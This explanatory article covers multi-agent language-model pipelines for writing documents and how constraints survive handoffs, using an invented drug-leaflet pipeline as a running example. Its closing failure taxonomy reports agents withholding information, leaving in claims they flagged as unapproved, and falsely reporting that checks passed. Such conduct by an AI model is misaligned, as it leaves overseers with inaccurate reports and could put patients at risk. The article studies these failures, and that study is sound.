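# Multi-agent language-model systems for writing: dividing roles, coordinating work and keeping constraints in force

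## What is a multi-agent writing pipeline, and what must it keep constant?

A multi-agent writing pipeline produces a document by dividing the work among several AI programs that pass their results along. One program may plan the text, others draft it, and another edits or checks it. People build these pipelines for documents that are long or must satisfy many requirements, such as grant proposals, bids for contracts and research reports. Whoever commissions the document states the requirements at the start. Most of the later programs work from what the previous one passed on, so every step must preserve a requirement for it to reliably affect the finished text.

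### The parts of a pipeline

The programs are language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and continue whatever text they receive. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gives the example of "I went to the", which a model might complete with "coffee shop". Because the input text, called the prompt, can describe a task in ordinary words, the same model can translate, summarise or write fiction without retraining. Each call to a model can take into account only a limited amount of text, called the context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the answer.

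An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and input, and does one part of a job. Many agents also have tools, such as web search. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) count tools, memory and communication protocols as the software that turns a model into an agent. The role is a job description in the prompt ("you are the editor"), and two agents with different roles may well be the same model. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they imply nothing about the mechanism.

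Suppose a hospital needs a leaflet for patients starting Zelmorin, an invented tablet that reduces the number of days adults have migraines. A hospital pharmacist writes the brief, the original statement of what the leaflet is and what requirements it must meet. Seven agents then do the work. The planner turns the brief into an outline. The researcher takes the doses and warnings from the approved label, the document that specifies what the drug is for and how to take it. Three section writers draft at the same time, one on what Zelmorin is for, one on how to take it, and one on side effects and when to get help. The editor joins the three sections and smooths the prose, and the checker compares the result with the requirements.

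Each of these steps is a stage. The orchestrator is the program or model that decides which agent runs next and what it receives. A handoff is the message or document that one stage passes to the next, such as the planner's outline. Some pipelines also keep a shared record, a store that several agents can read and write. With a shared record, the editor in the hospital's pipeline could look up the researcher's notes directly instead of relying on the section writers' paraphrases.

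### Where the approach came from

The earliest version was the prompt chain, in which the output of one model call becomes input to the next. Wu and colleagues introduced it with a writing task, which was to rewrite someone's blunt feedback on a presentation so that it was friendlier, gave concrete suggestions, and addressed all three problems in the talk. Given all this in one prompt, a model of the time wrote a mediocre paragraph that met only a few of the requirements. The researchers then used the same model in three steps, first to list the problems, then to suggest improvements for each, and finally to combine these into a friendly paragraph. The resulting paragraph covered all three problems. In their study with 20 participants, people got better results with a chain about 82% of the time.

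The work was originally split because a 2021 model could not satisfy three requirements together. A 2026 model would manage that paragraph in one call, and the case for splitting now rests more on long documents and on having a separate model check the draft. Wu and colleagues took the idea from crowdsourcing, where organisers had long divided big jobs into small tasks for many workers. The method has a known weakness, which is that a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones.

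In 2023 researchers moved from fixed chains to agents that converse. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired an agent that gave instructions with an agent that carried them out, and had the two complete a task by talking. In early trials the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back, or got stuck in endless message loops. Stricter prompts, with lines such as "Never forget our task!", were part of the remedy.

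Two other groups copied the organisation of a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divided the work into design, coding and testing. Context windows at the time could not hold all the agents' messages, so each phase received the solutions from earlier phases without the discussion behind them. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) set up five roles, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer. The paper compared free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes between players. Its agents therefore exchange documents in a fixed format and post them to a common pool, from which each role takes what is relevant to it. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a more general toolkit in which an agent's replies can come from a language model, a tool or a human.

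Systems designed for prose followed in 2024. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presented STORM. The system researched a topic through simulated interviews, drafted an outline, wrote the sections in parallel and joined them. The collected sources were usually too long for the context window, so each section's prompt contained only the sources that best matched its headings. For fiction, *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) separated agents that plan a story from agents that write it.

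By 2026 the method had reached ordinary office software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes a report-writing tool in which one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second reviews and improves the draft. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) evaluates a deployed multi-agent system that writes business bids in response to invitations to tender. Such work can involve many rules. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that drafts grant proposals of 20 to 40 pages for four funding bodies in China, the United States, Europe and Japan, each with its own section structure, length budgets, citation policy and compliance rules.

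### Five kinds of constraint

A constraint is a requirement on the text or the process. Sorting constraints by what it takes to check them is useful because a pipeline can handle one kind well and another poorly.

Facts to reproduce allow the least variation, because a dose or a telephone number is either right or wrong and cannot be paraphrased. In a grant proposal, the equivalent is the applicant's own record. Liu and colleagues' system compares the applicant's publication list with three scholarly databases before adding any of it to the text.

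Format and length constraints include word limits, headings and the order of sections. An ordinary program can count words or compare headings without a language model. Style and terminology constraints include reading level, tone and the use of one fixed term for each thing. A program can check some of these, for example by searching for a forbidden synonym, but a reader has to judge tone.

Exclusions state what must not appear in a text. Some are easy to enforce mechanically. FundingClaw, for example, has a step that deletes citations from sections where the funder forbids them. Others depend on judgement, like the line "Don't make it scary" in one of the story briefs that Huot and colleagues collected. An outline lists what goes into a text, so a ban has no natural place in it. A draft that obeys the ban contains no sign of it, so the next agent cannot infer the rule from the draft.

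Process rules specify what must happen and in what order, and they may leave no mark on the text. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 medical review, gives an example from its own preparation. One agent session re-screened 1,280 studies that the initial selection had passed over. A second session, without access to the first session's judgements, then assessed the 125 studies that the first had flagged and a random sample of 50 that it had excluded. The published article could have read the same even if the second session had been able to see those judgements.

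The brief for the Zelmorin leaflet contains twelve constraints.

| No. | Constraint | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the dose exactly: 5 mg once a day for seven days, then 10 mg once a day | Fact |
| 2 | List all three signs that need urgent care: swelling of the face, trouble breathing, fainting | Fact |
| 3 | Give the correct number of the hospital's medicines helpline | Fact |
| 4 | Stay within 600 words | Format and length |
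| 5 | Use the hospital's three standard headings, in their standard order | Format and length |
| 6 | Call the drug "Zelmorin" every time, with no chemical name or abbreviation | Style and terminology |
| 7 | Write at a sixth-grade reading level | Style and terminology |
| 8 | Make no claim that goes beyond the approved label | Exclusion |
| 9 | Do not mention other migraine medicines or compare Zelmorin with them | Exclusion |
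| 10 | Do not suggest that patients change or stop the dose on their own | Exclusion |
| 11 | Check every figure against the label before the text goes to a clinician | Process |
| 12 | Obtain a clinician's approval before release | Process |

A medical document may have to follow more than twelve rules. In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) drafted consent forms for clinical trials under 18 core rules, which they derived from guidelines of the FDA, the US drug regulator. Their system kept humans in the loop and complied with nearly all the rules, up to 30% better than GPT-4o on its own.

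Language models have often missed the sixth-grade reading level in constraint 7, which the US National Institutes of Health recommends for medical information. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of patient materials written by language models, and only three of the results it recorded reached that level. Most of the studies used a single prompt, and many tested models as old as ChatGPT 3.5, so the figure probably understates what current models can do.

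Constraints can also conflict. *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test in which six models, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote Chinese-language materials on giving newborns oxygen at home. One prompt asked only for a text that family caregivers could understand easily. Another also told the models to avoid professional terms, use everyday words and keep sentences short. The stricter prompt lowered the content-quality scores of all six models and did not make the texts meaningfully easier to understand or act on. The test used single prompts rather than a pipeline, but a pipeline could make the conflict harder to notice. If the hospital's orchestrator gives the warning signs to a section writer and the reading level to the editor, the editor may cut a warning to simplify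 a paragraph because it was never told that the warning was required.

### Retention and compliance

If the finished leaflet breaks a rule, either retention or compliance may have failed. Retention means that the constraint is still present in what a later stage receives, and compliance means that the stage follows it.

If the planner's outline replaces "within 600 words" with "keep it short", the section writers never receive the limit, and retention has failed. If the limit reaches the editor word for word and the editor still returns 740 words, retention is perfect but compliance has failed. A text can also comply by luck, because a section writer that never received the ban on naming other medicines may happen not to name any. Anyone who inspects only the final leaflet will score that as a success, and may be surprised when the same pipeline breaks the rule in the next drug's leaflet.

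The repairs differ as well. If a constraint was lost in a handoff, the repair is to improve the handoff or to re-ground the later agent, which means showing it the original brief again. If the agent could see the constraint but its output broke it anyway, another reminder may do little, and checking the output seems more likely to work. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in agents that edit files and run commands. There can be a rule that still appears in the prompt or the summary but "no longer governs the action that matters". They call this constraint drift when the rule is critical to safety.

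A constraint can be broken at a single stage or weakened gradually over several. If the writer of the dosing section types 50 mg for 5 mg, comparing that stage's input with its output will reveal the error. Gradual changes have no single origin. The label may state that Zelmorin can reduce the number of migraine days in adults. The section writer shortens this to "Zelmorin reduces migraines", and the editor, wanting a livelier opening, changes it to "Zelmorin stops migraines", a claim the regulator never approved. A text can also gradually exceed its length limit as each stage adds a helpful sentence.

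This departure from the brief as work passes through stages or revisions is called drift. It is harder to catch than a wrong dose because each edit looks defensible on its own. A checker that compares each version only with the previous one may pass them all, and the breach of constraint 8 becomes plain only when someone compares the last version with the label.

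## How is the work divided, and who decides what runs next?

A checker can compare the leaflet with the approved label only if the pipeline gives it the label. What each agent receives depends on how the job is divided and on who calls the agents, in what order and with what input. Designers usually make these decisions to gain speed or improve the prose, and how a constraint travels between agents is a side effect.

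### Ways to cut up the job

The Zelmorin pipeline divides the work by both activity and section. Its planner, researcher, editor and checker each do a different job, while its three section writers each write a different part of the leaflet.

Dividing by activity lets each agent have instructions for one kind of work. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, describe a system that writes security reports for small companies. They began with four agents, one of which both identified likely threats and judged the company's existing defences. The output was noticeably worse than when each of those jobs had its own agent, and trial and error led them to use six agents. The drawback of dividing by activity is that every boundary between activities requires a handoff. In the hospital's pipeline, for example, the planner receives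 the requirement for a sixth-grade reading level and has to pass it on to the writers and the editor.

The work on a long document can be divided by part. In *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for research in applied mathematics, a coordinator plans a paper's chapters and gives each one to a separate writer, along with the files that writer needs. The coordinator then calls one review for completeness and another for writing quality. This division works well for a fact that belongs in one chapter, but not for a limit on the whole text, because no single chapter writer can keep a paper within its total length.

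Other designs give the agents different expertise. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026) has an expert agent that asks about a summary's content and an editor agent that asks about its language. A writer agent answers and revises, and an evaluator judges whether each revision improves on the previous version. A constraint has to fall within an agent's speciality to be checked. The editor could check the reading level, but neither the editor nor the expert is clearly responsible for the ban on comparing Zelmorin with other medicines. Because the evaluator compares each revision only with the previous version, it could also miss gradual drift.

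A single agent can also do all the work, moving through named stages. It then never has to hand the brief to another agent, as long as the whole working history fits in the context window.

### Agents' Room, a design from 2024

Agents' Room, the fiction-writing system that Huot and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is worth examining in detail because its algorithm is short and shows exactly what each agent receives. Its scores are out of date because it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024, but later systems still use the same components.

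The system keeps a shared record, which the researchers call a scratchpad. Each run goes as follows.

1. The program copies the writing prompt into an empty scratchpad.
2. The orchestrator reads the scratchpad and picks the next agent. It stops when no agent is left or when the run reaches a maximum number of steps.
3. The chosen agent reads the scratchpad and returns a text.
4. The program adds this text to the end of the scratchpad, under the agent's label.
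5. If the agent is a writing agent, the program also adds the text to the end of the story. The loop then returns to step 2.

Four planning agents write only to the scratchpad. They describe the central conflict, the characters, the setting and the plot, in that order. Five writing agents then produce the exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. When the last one runs, the scratchpad contains the original prompt, four plans and four finished sections.

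Huot and colleagues' orchestrator calls agents in the same fixed order for every story, and the agents share a record. In principle, the orchestrator could be a model that chooses agents as it goes, but they used a fixed order because, they argue, narrative theory already suggests a good one.

This design retains the brief almost perfectly, because the brief enters the scratchpad first, no agent rewrites it, and every agent's prompt ends with the scratchpad. The finished story can still break the brief. One of the prompts asks for a science fiction story of 850 to 900 words that begins with a time traveller waking up on a frozen tundra and does not end happily. In the Agents' Room story, a wolf kills the traveller, so the ending complies, but he is already on his feet in the opening lines and the story is more than twice the maximum length. The single-call version from the same model also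 left out the waking up, but it did not exceed the word limit.

The overrun was typical. Across the test prompts, stories from the full system with unmodified models averaged 3,034 words, compared with 1,207 for a single call and 1,439 for the human writers. The likely cause is that all five writing agents can read the limit of "850 to 900 words", but none is told how long its own section should be. The instructions tell each agent which part of the story to write and, except for the last agent, not to end the story. The five sections are then joined together, and no agent edits the result.

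The researchers tested the system on 55 prompts. They compared three versions (planning agents only, writing agents only, and both) with several baselines that used the same model. Some baselines wrote the story in one call, with or without instructions to plan or reflect first. Another planned in one call and wrote in a second. Judges who were writers or had degrees in related subjects made 9,900 pairwise ratings of plot, creativity, development, language and overall quality. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

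The judges preferred the versions with writing agents to the plain single-call stories on every dimension, but they preferred human-written stories to all the machine-written ones. Planning agents followed by one simple writer did not do well. Only a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the more demanding baselines. It preferred the full system to the single call with planning instructions for about 75% of the prompts, and to the two-call version for about 67%.

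These results are weak evidence of whether a team of agents keeps to its brief, because the judges were told to rate the writing rather than how well a story followed the prompt, and were discouraged from attending to word counts. Dividing the story into sections also made it more repetitive. On a measure of how often three-word sequences recur within a story, the full system scored 44.7, the single call 28.8 and the human writers 15.5. One judge noticed whole paragraphs repeating. Every writing agent could read the earlier sections and had instructions not to re-explain them, so this too was a failure to follow instructions rather than to retain information.

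### Stages and personas

GEIS, a system for Wikipedia-style articles, organises the work by stage instead of by role. Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026), in *GEIS*, put the whole writing process into one skill, which is a file of instructions that a model loads when the task matches the file's description. The skill has six stages:

- Request restates the objective, audience, type of output and constraints.
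- Plan produces an outline with the expected depth of each section.
- Draft writes the full article.
- Audit checks structure, factual consistency, clarity, usefulness and fit with the audience.
- Refine repairs the weak parts.
- Deliver outputs only the finished text.

Separate skills fetch web evidence and images and draw diagrams. Request is a sensible place to catch a missing requirement, because the constraints are listed explicitly before any drafting. The later Audit is the weak point, because the checks that Zhang and colleagues list for it do not include rechecking the constraints from Request one by one. A forbidden claim could therefore pass an audit that covers only structure and clarity.

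In a test of GEIS on 20 topics, GPT-5.4 did the writing and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored the results. GEIS averaged 82.1 points out of 100, against 74.1 for GPT-5.4 writing without any skills. Some of that gain came from pictures, since the missing skills included those for images and diagrams. On the 70 points for structure and content, GEIS scored 58.8 and STORM, an older pipeline built on simulated interviews, scored 51.0.

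Another experiment turned recurring criticisms from the scoring model into eight permanent rules in the writing skill, such as a minimum number of sources and a mandatory conclusion. The average score rose from 82.90 to 86.95, and 17 of the 20 articles improved. The article on autonomous agents lost five points, and two others lost two each. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to applying the same rules to articles that already had a good structure or more academic depth. A rule in the skill file applies to every future article without any handoff, even those it does not suit.

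Sillano, Arbore and De Russis (2026), in *A Persona-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Varied Narrative Generation*, take division by expertise further with a system that creates new agents for each story. One component breaks the prompt into tasks, and another writes a persona for each task, with an age, a background and a writing style. The agents then work in one of two modes. In Relay, they write in turn, each building on the previous agent's text. In Ensemble, up to five of them write separate segments at the same time, and a synthesizer merges the segments into one story.

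The researchers wanted variety, so they measured how far each story was from one that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single call. They used cosine distance between numerical representations of the texts, where 0 means no measured difference, and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

| | Single call | Relay | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning | reference | 0.276 | 0.190 |
| Distance in style | reference | 0.198 | 0.040 |
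| Time per story | 14 seconds | 106 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Tokens (word pieces) per story | 590 | 9,526 | 8,637 |

The distances are hard to interpret because they are measured from the single-call story, and a second story from the same model would also have been some distance from it. The comparison doesn't include that baseline. The teams also used other models besides GPT-5.2, so the personas may not account for all of the difference. Sillano and colleagues did not measure quality or coherence.

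Sillano and colleagues attribute Relay's larger shift to each agent reinterpreting what it receives, with the changes adding up along the chain. That is desirable in fiction, but in a patient leaflet the same process would be drift away from the constraints. Ensemble's merging step, by contrast, pulled the style almost all the way back to the default. A final editor that is good at making three writers sound alike may therefore also erase an unusual tone that the brief asked for.

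### What each agent receives

Most systems combine several ways of coordinating agents. The table separates them, because each one sends constraints along a different path.

| Arrangement | Who decides what runs next | What an agent receives | Where a constraint has to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The designer, in advance | The previous stage's output | Through every handoff in turn |
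| Shared record | The designer or an orchestrator | The record, or the parts relevant to its role | Into the record once, and from there into each agent's input |
| Central orchestrator | A program or model, during the run | Whatever the orchestrator selects | Through the orchestrator's selection for each call |
| Parallel writers | An orchestrator, which starts them together | An assignment and usually a shared plan, but not the other drafts | Into every assignment, with limits on the whole text split into shares |
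| Open conversation | The participants, through their messages | The messages so far | Through the conversation, among many newer messages |

Gupta and colleagues saw the weakness of a fixed sequence in their early prototypes. The first agent recorded the client's profile, including its size and resources, but the profile had been lost by the time the fifth agent wrote the recommendations, so that agent proposed measures the company clearly could not carry out. They then gave all six agents a shared record and had the fifth agent re-read the profile before writing. They report that this solved the problem, but they did not run a controlled comparison.

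The case study suggests that this solved only part of the problem. Three security professionals reviewed the report for a 15-person company and mainly complained that the timeline was optimistic for a firm with no IT staff or security budget. The agent had access to the company's profile, but the plan still did not fully fit it.

A shared record also grows with every stage. When Gupta and colleagues ran the full pipeline on a smaller graphics card, with a context window of 4,096 tokens, all 30 attempts failed. Leading models accept far more text, but a hospital that keeps its data on its own modest hardware could hit the same limit.

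Writing sections in parallel is faster, but results have been mixed. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a research tool whose early versions had agents write sections of a report at the same time. The reports were disjointed because the agents were poorly coordinated. LangChain kept the parallel agents for research but moved all the writing into one final model call, which receives the research brief and all the findings. That call has all the requirements, and there are no separately written sections to reconcile. LangChain gave no measurements of the change's effect.

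A more recent system went back to parallel writers, with much more coordination. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, September 2026) describes a pipeline in which several planners first agree on a detailed specification of the report. Each section writer then receives the user's original request, the entire specification and one assignment, and does its own research. After a program joins the sections, a global editor reads the draft and decides, for example, which of two sections should keep a finding that both describe. Local editors then make the changes.

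In one recorded run, the user wanted a review of investment methods up to April 2024. The specification included that cut-off date as a shared boundary, so every writer could get it from either the specification or the request.

The LongCat team also gave the same specification to a single agent that researched and wrote the whole report. The full pipeline scored 48.68 on one benchmark of research reports and 79.14 on another, compared with 45.64 and 78.49 for the single agent. Without its editors, the pipeline scored only slightly lower, at 48.60 and 78.00. The small differences on the second benchmark may be noise. On that benchmark, the finished system scored higher than three commercial research tools for explicit requirements (86.97), but its 66.27 for instruction following trailed two of them, which each scored roughly 74. Giving every writer the original request seems to help more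 with what a report must contain than with how it must be done.

Some parallel systems don't repeat the request in this way. *CogGen* (2026) coordinates its section writers by giving them all the same global outline, so a requirement is only certain to reach them if it is in the outline. *SearchArt* (2026) clears the planning history before writing begins, isolates the chapter writers from one another, and has an agent read all the chapters at the end to make the style consistent.

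Writing the sections in order avoids some of this repair work. The writer in *AgentDisCo* (2026) receives the user's question, the outline and the earlier chapters each time. *TVIR* (2026) saves space by passing on only the titles, summaries and subsection structures of earlier sections. This should prevent repetition, but may not show the next writer the exact terms they used. The tender-writing system in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* drafts sections in parallel but answers the questions within each section in order, so that terms and figures stay consistent.

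Open conversation is the least predictable way to decide what runs next, as the message loops in CAMEL's early trials showed. It can be steadier if the requirements are kept outside the conversation. Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) tested such a design in *COWRITER*, with a human author as a participant and all agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The Leader talks with the author and edits the document. The Monitor watches the messages and edits, and keeps a Writing Log that includes the goal, the audience and the constraints. It attaches the log and a short list of reminders to each message or edit it passes to the Leader. One reminder gives the target word count and the current count, which ordinary code calculates. In one session shown in the paper, an author asked for every source to go into the text, and the reminders showed 1,150 words against a target of 875 and included a warning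 about going over. The author had asked for 750 to 1,000 words, and the Monitor had apparently replaced that range with its midpoint, which was harmless here but did change the brief.

The Reviewer runs only when the Leader calls it. It reads the document and the writing goal and can look things up in the sources, but it does not receive the chat, because Amar and colleagues wanted its judgement to be independent of how the text was written. The drawback is that the Reviewer does not see a requirement the author mentioned only in the chat unless the Monitor wrote it into the goal.

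Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with CoWriter and another with a plain chat and document editor that used the same model. Eleven found CoWriter more engaging, and two preferred the plain version. Eleven would choose CoWriter for their next writing task, and one would choose the plain version. The students responded directly to 235 of CoWriter's questions and suggestions, compared with 109 in the plain version. Independent raters also tended to prefer the CoWriter posts, especially for their language and how interesting they were. Because the plain version lacked the log, the reminders, the Reviewer and the guided workflow, the study cannot isolate the effect of repeating the word count.

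### The leaflet in two arrangements

Suppose the hospital first runs all its agents one after another, including the three section writers. Each agent receives only what the previous one passed on, and each section writer adds its section to the text so far.

The planner has the brief and writes an outline. The outline naturally includes the standard headings (constraint 5), because an outline consists of headings. It includes the bans on unapproved claims, on other migraine medicines and on advice to change the dose (8, 9 and 10) only if the planner adds them as a separate list. If the planner omits the helpline number (3), the researcher will not find it on the drug's label, because the number belongs to the hospital.

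The checker comes last and receives only the editor's text. Without the label it cannot check any figures, so constraint 11 fails even if the checker reports no problems. It may also not be told that a clinician has to approve the leaflet (constraint 12).

The line does let the second and third writers see that the first one wrote "Zelmorin", and they will probably do the same (6). They can also see how much space is left, if they were given the 600-word limit (4). But the last writer has to fit into whatever space remains. If the first two sections use 500 words, the third has only 100 for all the side effects and the three signs that need urgent care (2).

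Suppose an orchestrator starts the three section writers at the same time and gives each the full brief, the researcher's notes and one heading. All three writers receive the bans and the helpline number word for word, and the program can join their sections in the standard order.

The leaflet is now more likely to exceed its length limit. Each writer sees the 600-word limit but not the other drafts, so three sections of 300 words, each reasonable on its own, make a leaflet of 900. This is the Agents' Room problem on a small scale, and the orchestrator can reduce it by giving each section its own word limit. Wording that the brief does not fix will also vary between sections, with "tablet" in one and "pill" in the next.

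Contradictions between sections are more serious. The writer of the dosing section may tell patients never to stop taking Zelmorin without asking a doctor. The writer on side effects, who also has to say when to get help, may tell them to stop at once if their face swells. That advice may be medically sensible, but it conflicts with the dosing section and constraint 10. Someone has to notice the conflict after the sections are combined, and a clinician should probably resolve it.

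The risk grows if the orchestrator saves space by sending each writer only the constraints that look relevant. It might send the ban on mentioning other medicines only to the writer explaining what Zelmorin is for, because a comparison seems most likely there. The writer covering side effects could then write that the nausea is milder than with older migraine tablets.

Process rules benefit most from this arrangement, at least if the orchestrator is an ordinary program. It can run the comparison with the label before it sends the text to the clinician, and block release until the clinician approves. No agent then has to pass on constraints 11 and 12 in its own words. If the orchestrator is a language model, both rules are again lines in a prompt, and the model may skip a step that a program would have enforced.

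## Does a team of agents do better than one, and where do teams fail?

The hospital could drop the pipeline and give one model the brief, the label and the whole job. It is hard to test whether seven agents would write a better leaflet, because a team usually has more resources than a single model.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Suppose the team's researcher can open the approved label, while the single model has to rely on what it learned in training. The team will get more doses right because of the label, which the single model could also have been given. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) builds on a formal result by Ao and colleagues about this problem. If two arrangements differ in their tools, their source material or the length of the record they can read, nobody can tell from the scores whether better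 organisation or extra information made the difference.

The number of tokens matters for the same reason. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that teams used between 4 and 220 times as many input tokens as single agents across seven datasets. Given that many tokens, a single agent could draft the leaflet, compare it with the label and revise it several times.

Equal budgets also have a drawback, because seven agents must share what one agent would have had. A matched test shows which arrangement makes better use of a given budget, but a team that loses such a test could still win with more money. A hospital that produces a few leaflets a year might happily pay the extra.

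### When teams won and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large matched comparison on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them.
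- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked what came back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let the agents exchange messages directly.

Every arrangement had the same task prompts, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for the best and worst teams, so a rise from 0.349 to 0.631 is shown as +80.8%.

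| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information across web pages | 0.318 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 0.629 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
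| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Over all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular task.

The logs suggest why financial analysis and Minecraft came out so differently. A single agent researching a merger went through news and then company filings, and covered neither in depth. The centralised team gave regulatory news, filings and the effects on operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The team made the recipe and the inventory separate jobs, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

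The Zelmorin leaflet seems to have something in common with both. If the facts were scattered over a dozen long documents, several researchers could usefully read them in parallel. Fitting twelve requirements into 600 words is more like the crafting task, since every sentence one writer adds leaves the others less room.

Kim and colleagues also argue that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make the results worse. This held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark. I would be wary of applying the threshold to a leaflet, though.

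A single agent already scored 63% on the office tasks, yet the decentralised team did slightly better. The threshold depends on a statistical term that describes how the benefit of extra agents falls as the single agent's score rises, and the evidence for that term was only suggestive after correction for multiple tests. It is also not obvious how to compare completing 45% of coding tasks with writing a document that meets ten of its twelve constraints.

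The paper also reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

The most relevant error for a writing pipeline is probably what Kim and colleagues call context omission, failing to use something established earlier in the run. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. Dividing the work therefore doesn't have to lose information, at least when an orchestrator receives and combines all the agents' output.

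### One model in every role

A team splits a job into steps and gives those steps to separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) tested whether using separate agents matters by having one model carry out every step of multi-agent workflows in a single conversation. When a workflow called for a reviewer, for example, the program added the reviewer's instructions to the end of the conversation, and the same model continued.

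Replacing a team with a single conversation in which one model plays every role should make no difference if all the agents run on that model and read the same history, because the model receives the same text at each step. Real pipelines usually show each agent only part of the history, so a single conversation gives the model more useful information but also more text that could distract it.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table compares separate agents with a single conversation for two sets of workflows. AFlow, an existing program, designed one set, and Xu and colleagues' program, OneFlow, designed the other.

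| Benchmark | AFlow: separate agents | AFlow: one conversation | OneFlow: separate agents | OneFlow: one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

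The single conversation roughly matched the team, with a clear loss for AFlow on HotpotQA, where the answers combine facts from several documents. The single conversation was also usually cheaper, because a model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already processed. For GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues estimate that AFlow's cost on HotpotQA would fall from $1.44 to $0.53, but they did not measure this saving.

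The hospital could therefore keep the steps and drop the separate agents. One model would plan, research, write and check, with the brief still in its context window at the end. The check would no longer be independent, because the model would have seen how the draft was written.

None of these benchmarks requires finished prose, and the writing experiments described earlier are less tightly controlled. LongCat's single agent nearly matched the full pipeline, and Agents' Room clearly used more tokens than the single call, since its stories were much longer.

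### Fourteen ways to fail

It is hard to tell from a team's score what went wrong inside it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 logs from seven systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, a successor to AutoGen. Human experts first read 150 logs and listed the types of failure they found. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately reached a high agreement of 0.88. A language model then labelled all the logs, and its agreement with the human annotators was 0.77.

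The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups. System design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. The table describes eleven of the types in terms of the Zelmorin pipeline and leaves out the other three, which are rare.

| Group | Failure | Share of labels | What it could look like in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% | The editor simplifies the same paragraph again and again |
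| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | The editor and checker go on exchanging versions after the leaflet meets every constraint |
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | The leaflet has 740 words |
| System design | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | The editor goes back to a draft from before a dose correction |
| Misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | The editor notes that "stops migraines" goes beyond the label, then leaves it in |
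| Misalignment | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The first section turns into a general article about migraine |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | The planner finds two helpline numbers and picks one |
| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% | The researcher finds a warning on the label and leaves it out of the notes |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | The checker compares 50 mg with the label's 5 mg and reports a match |
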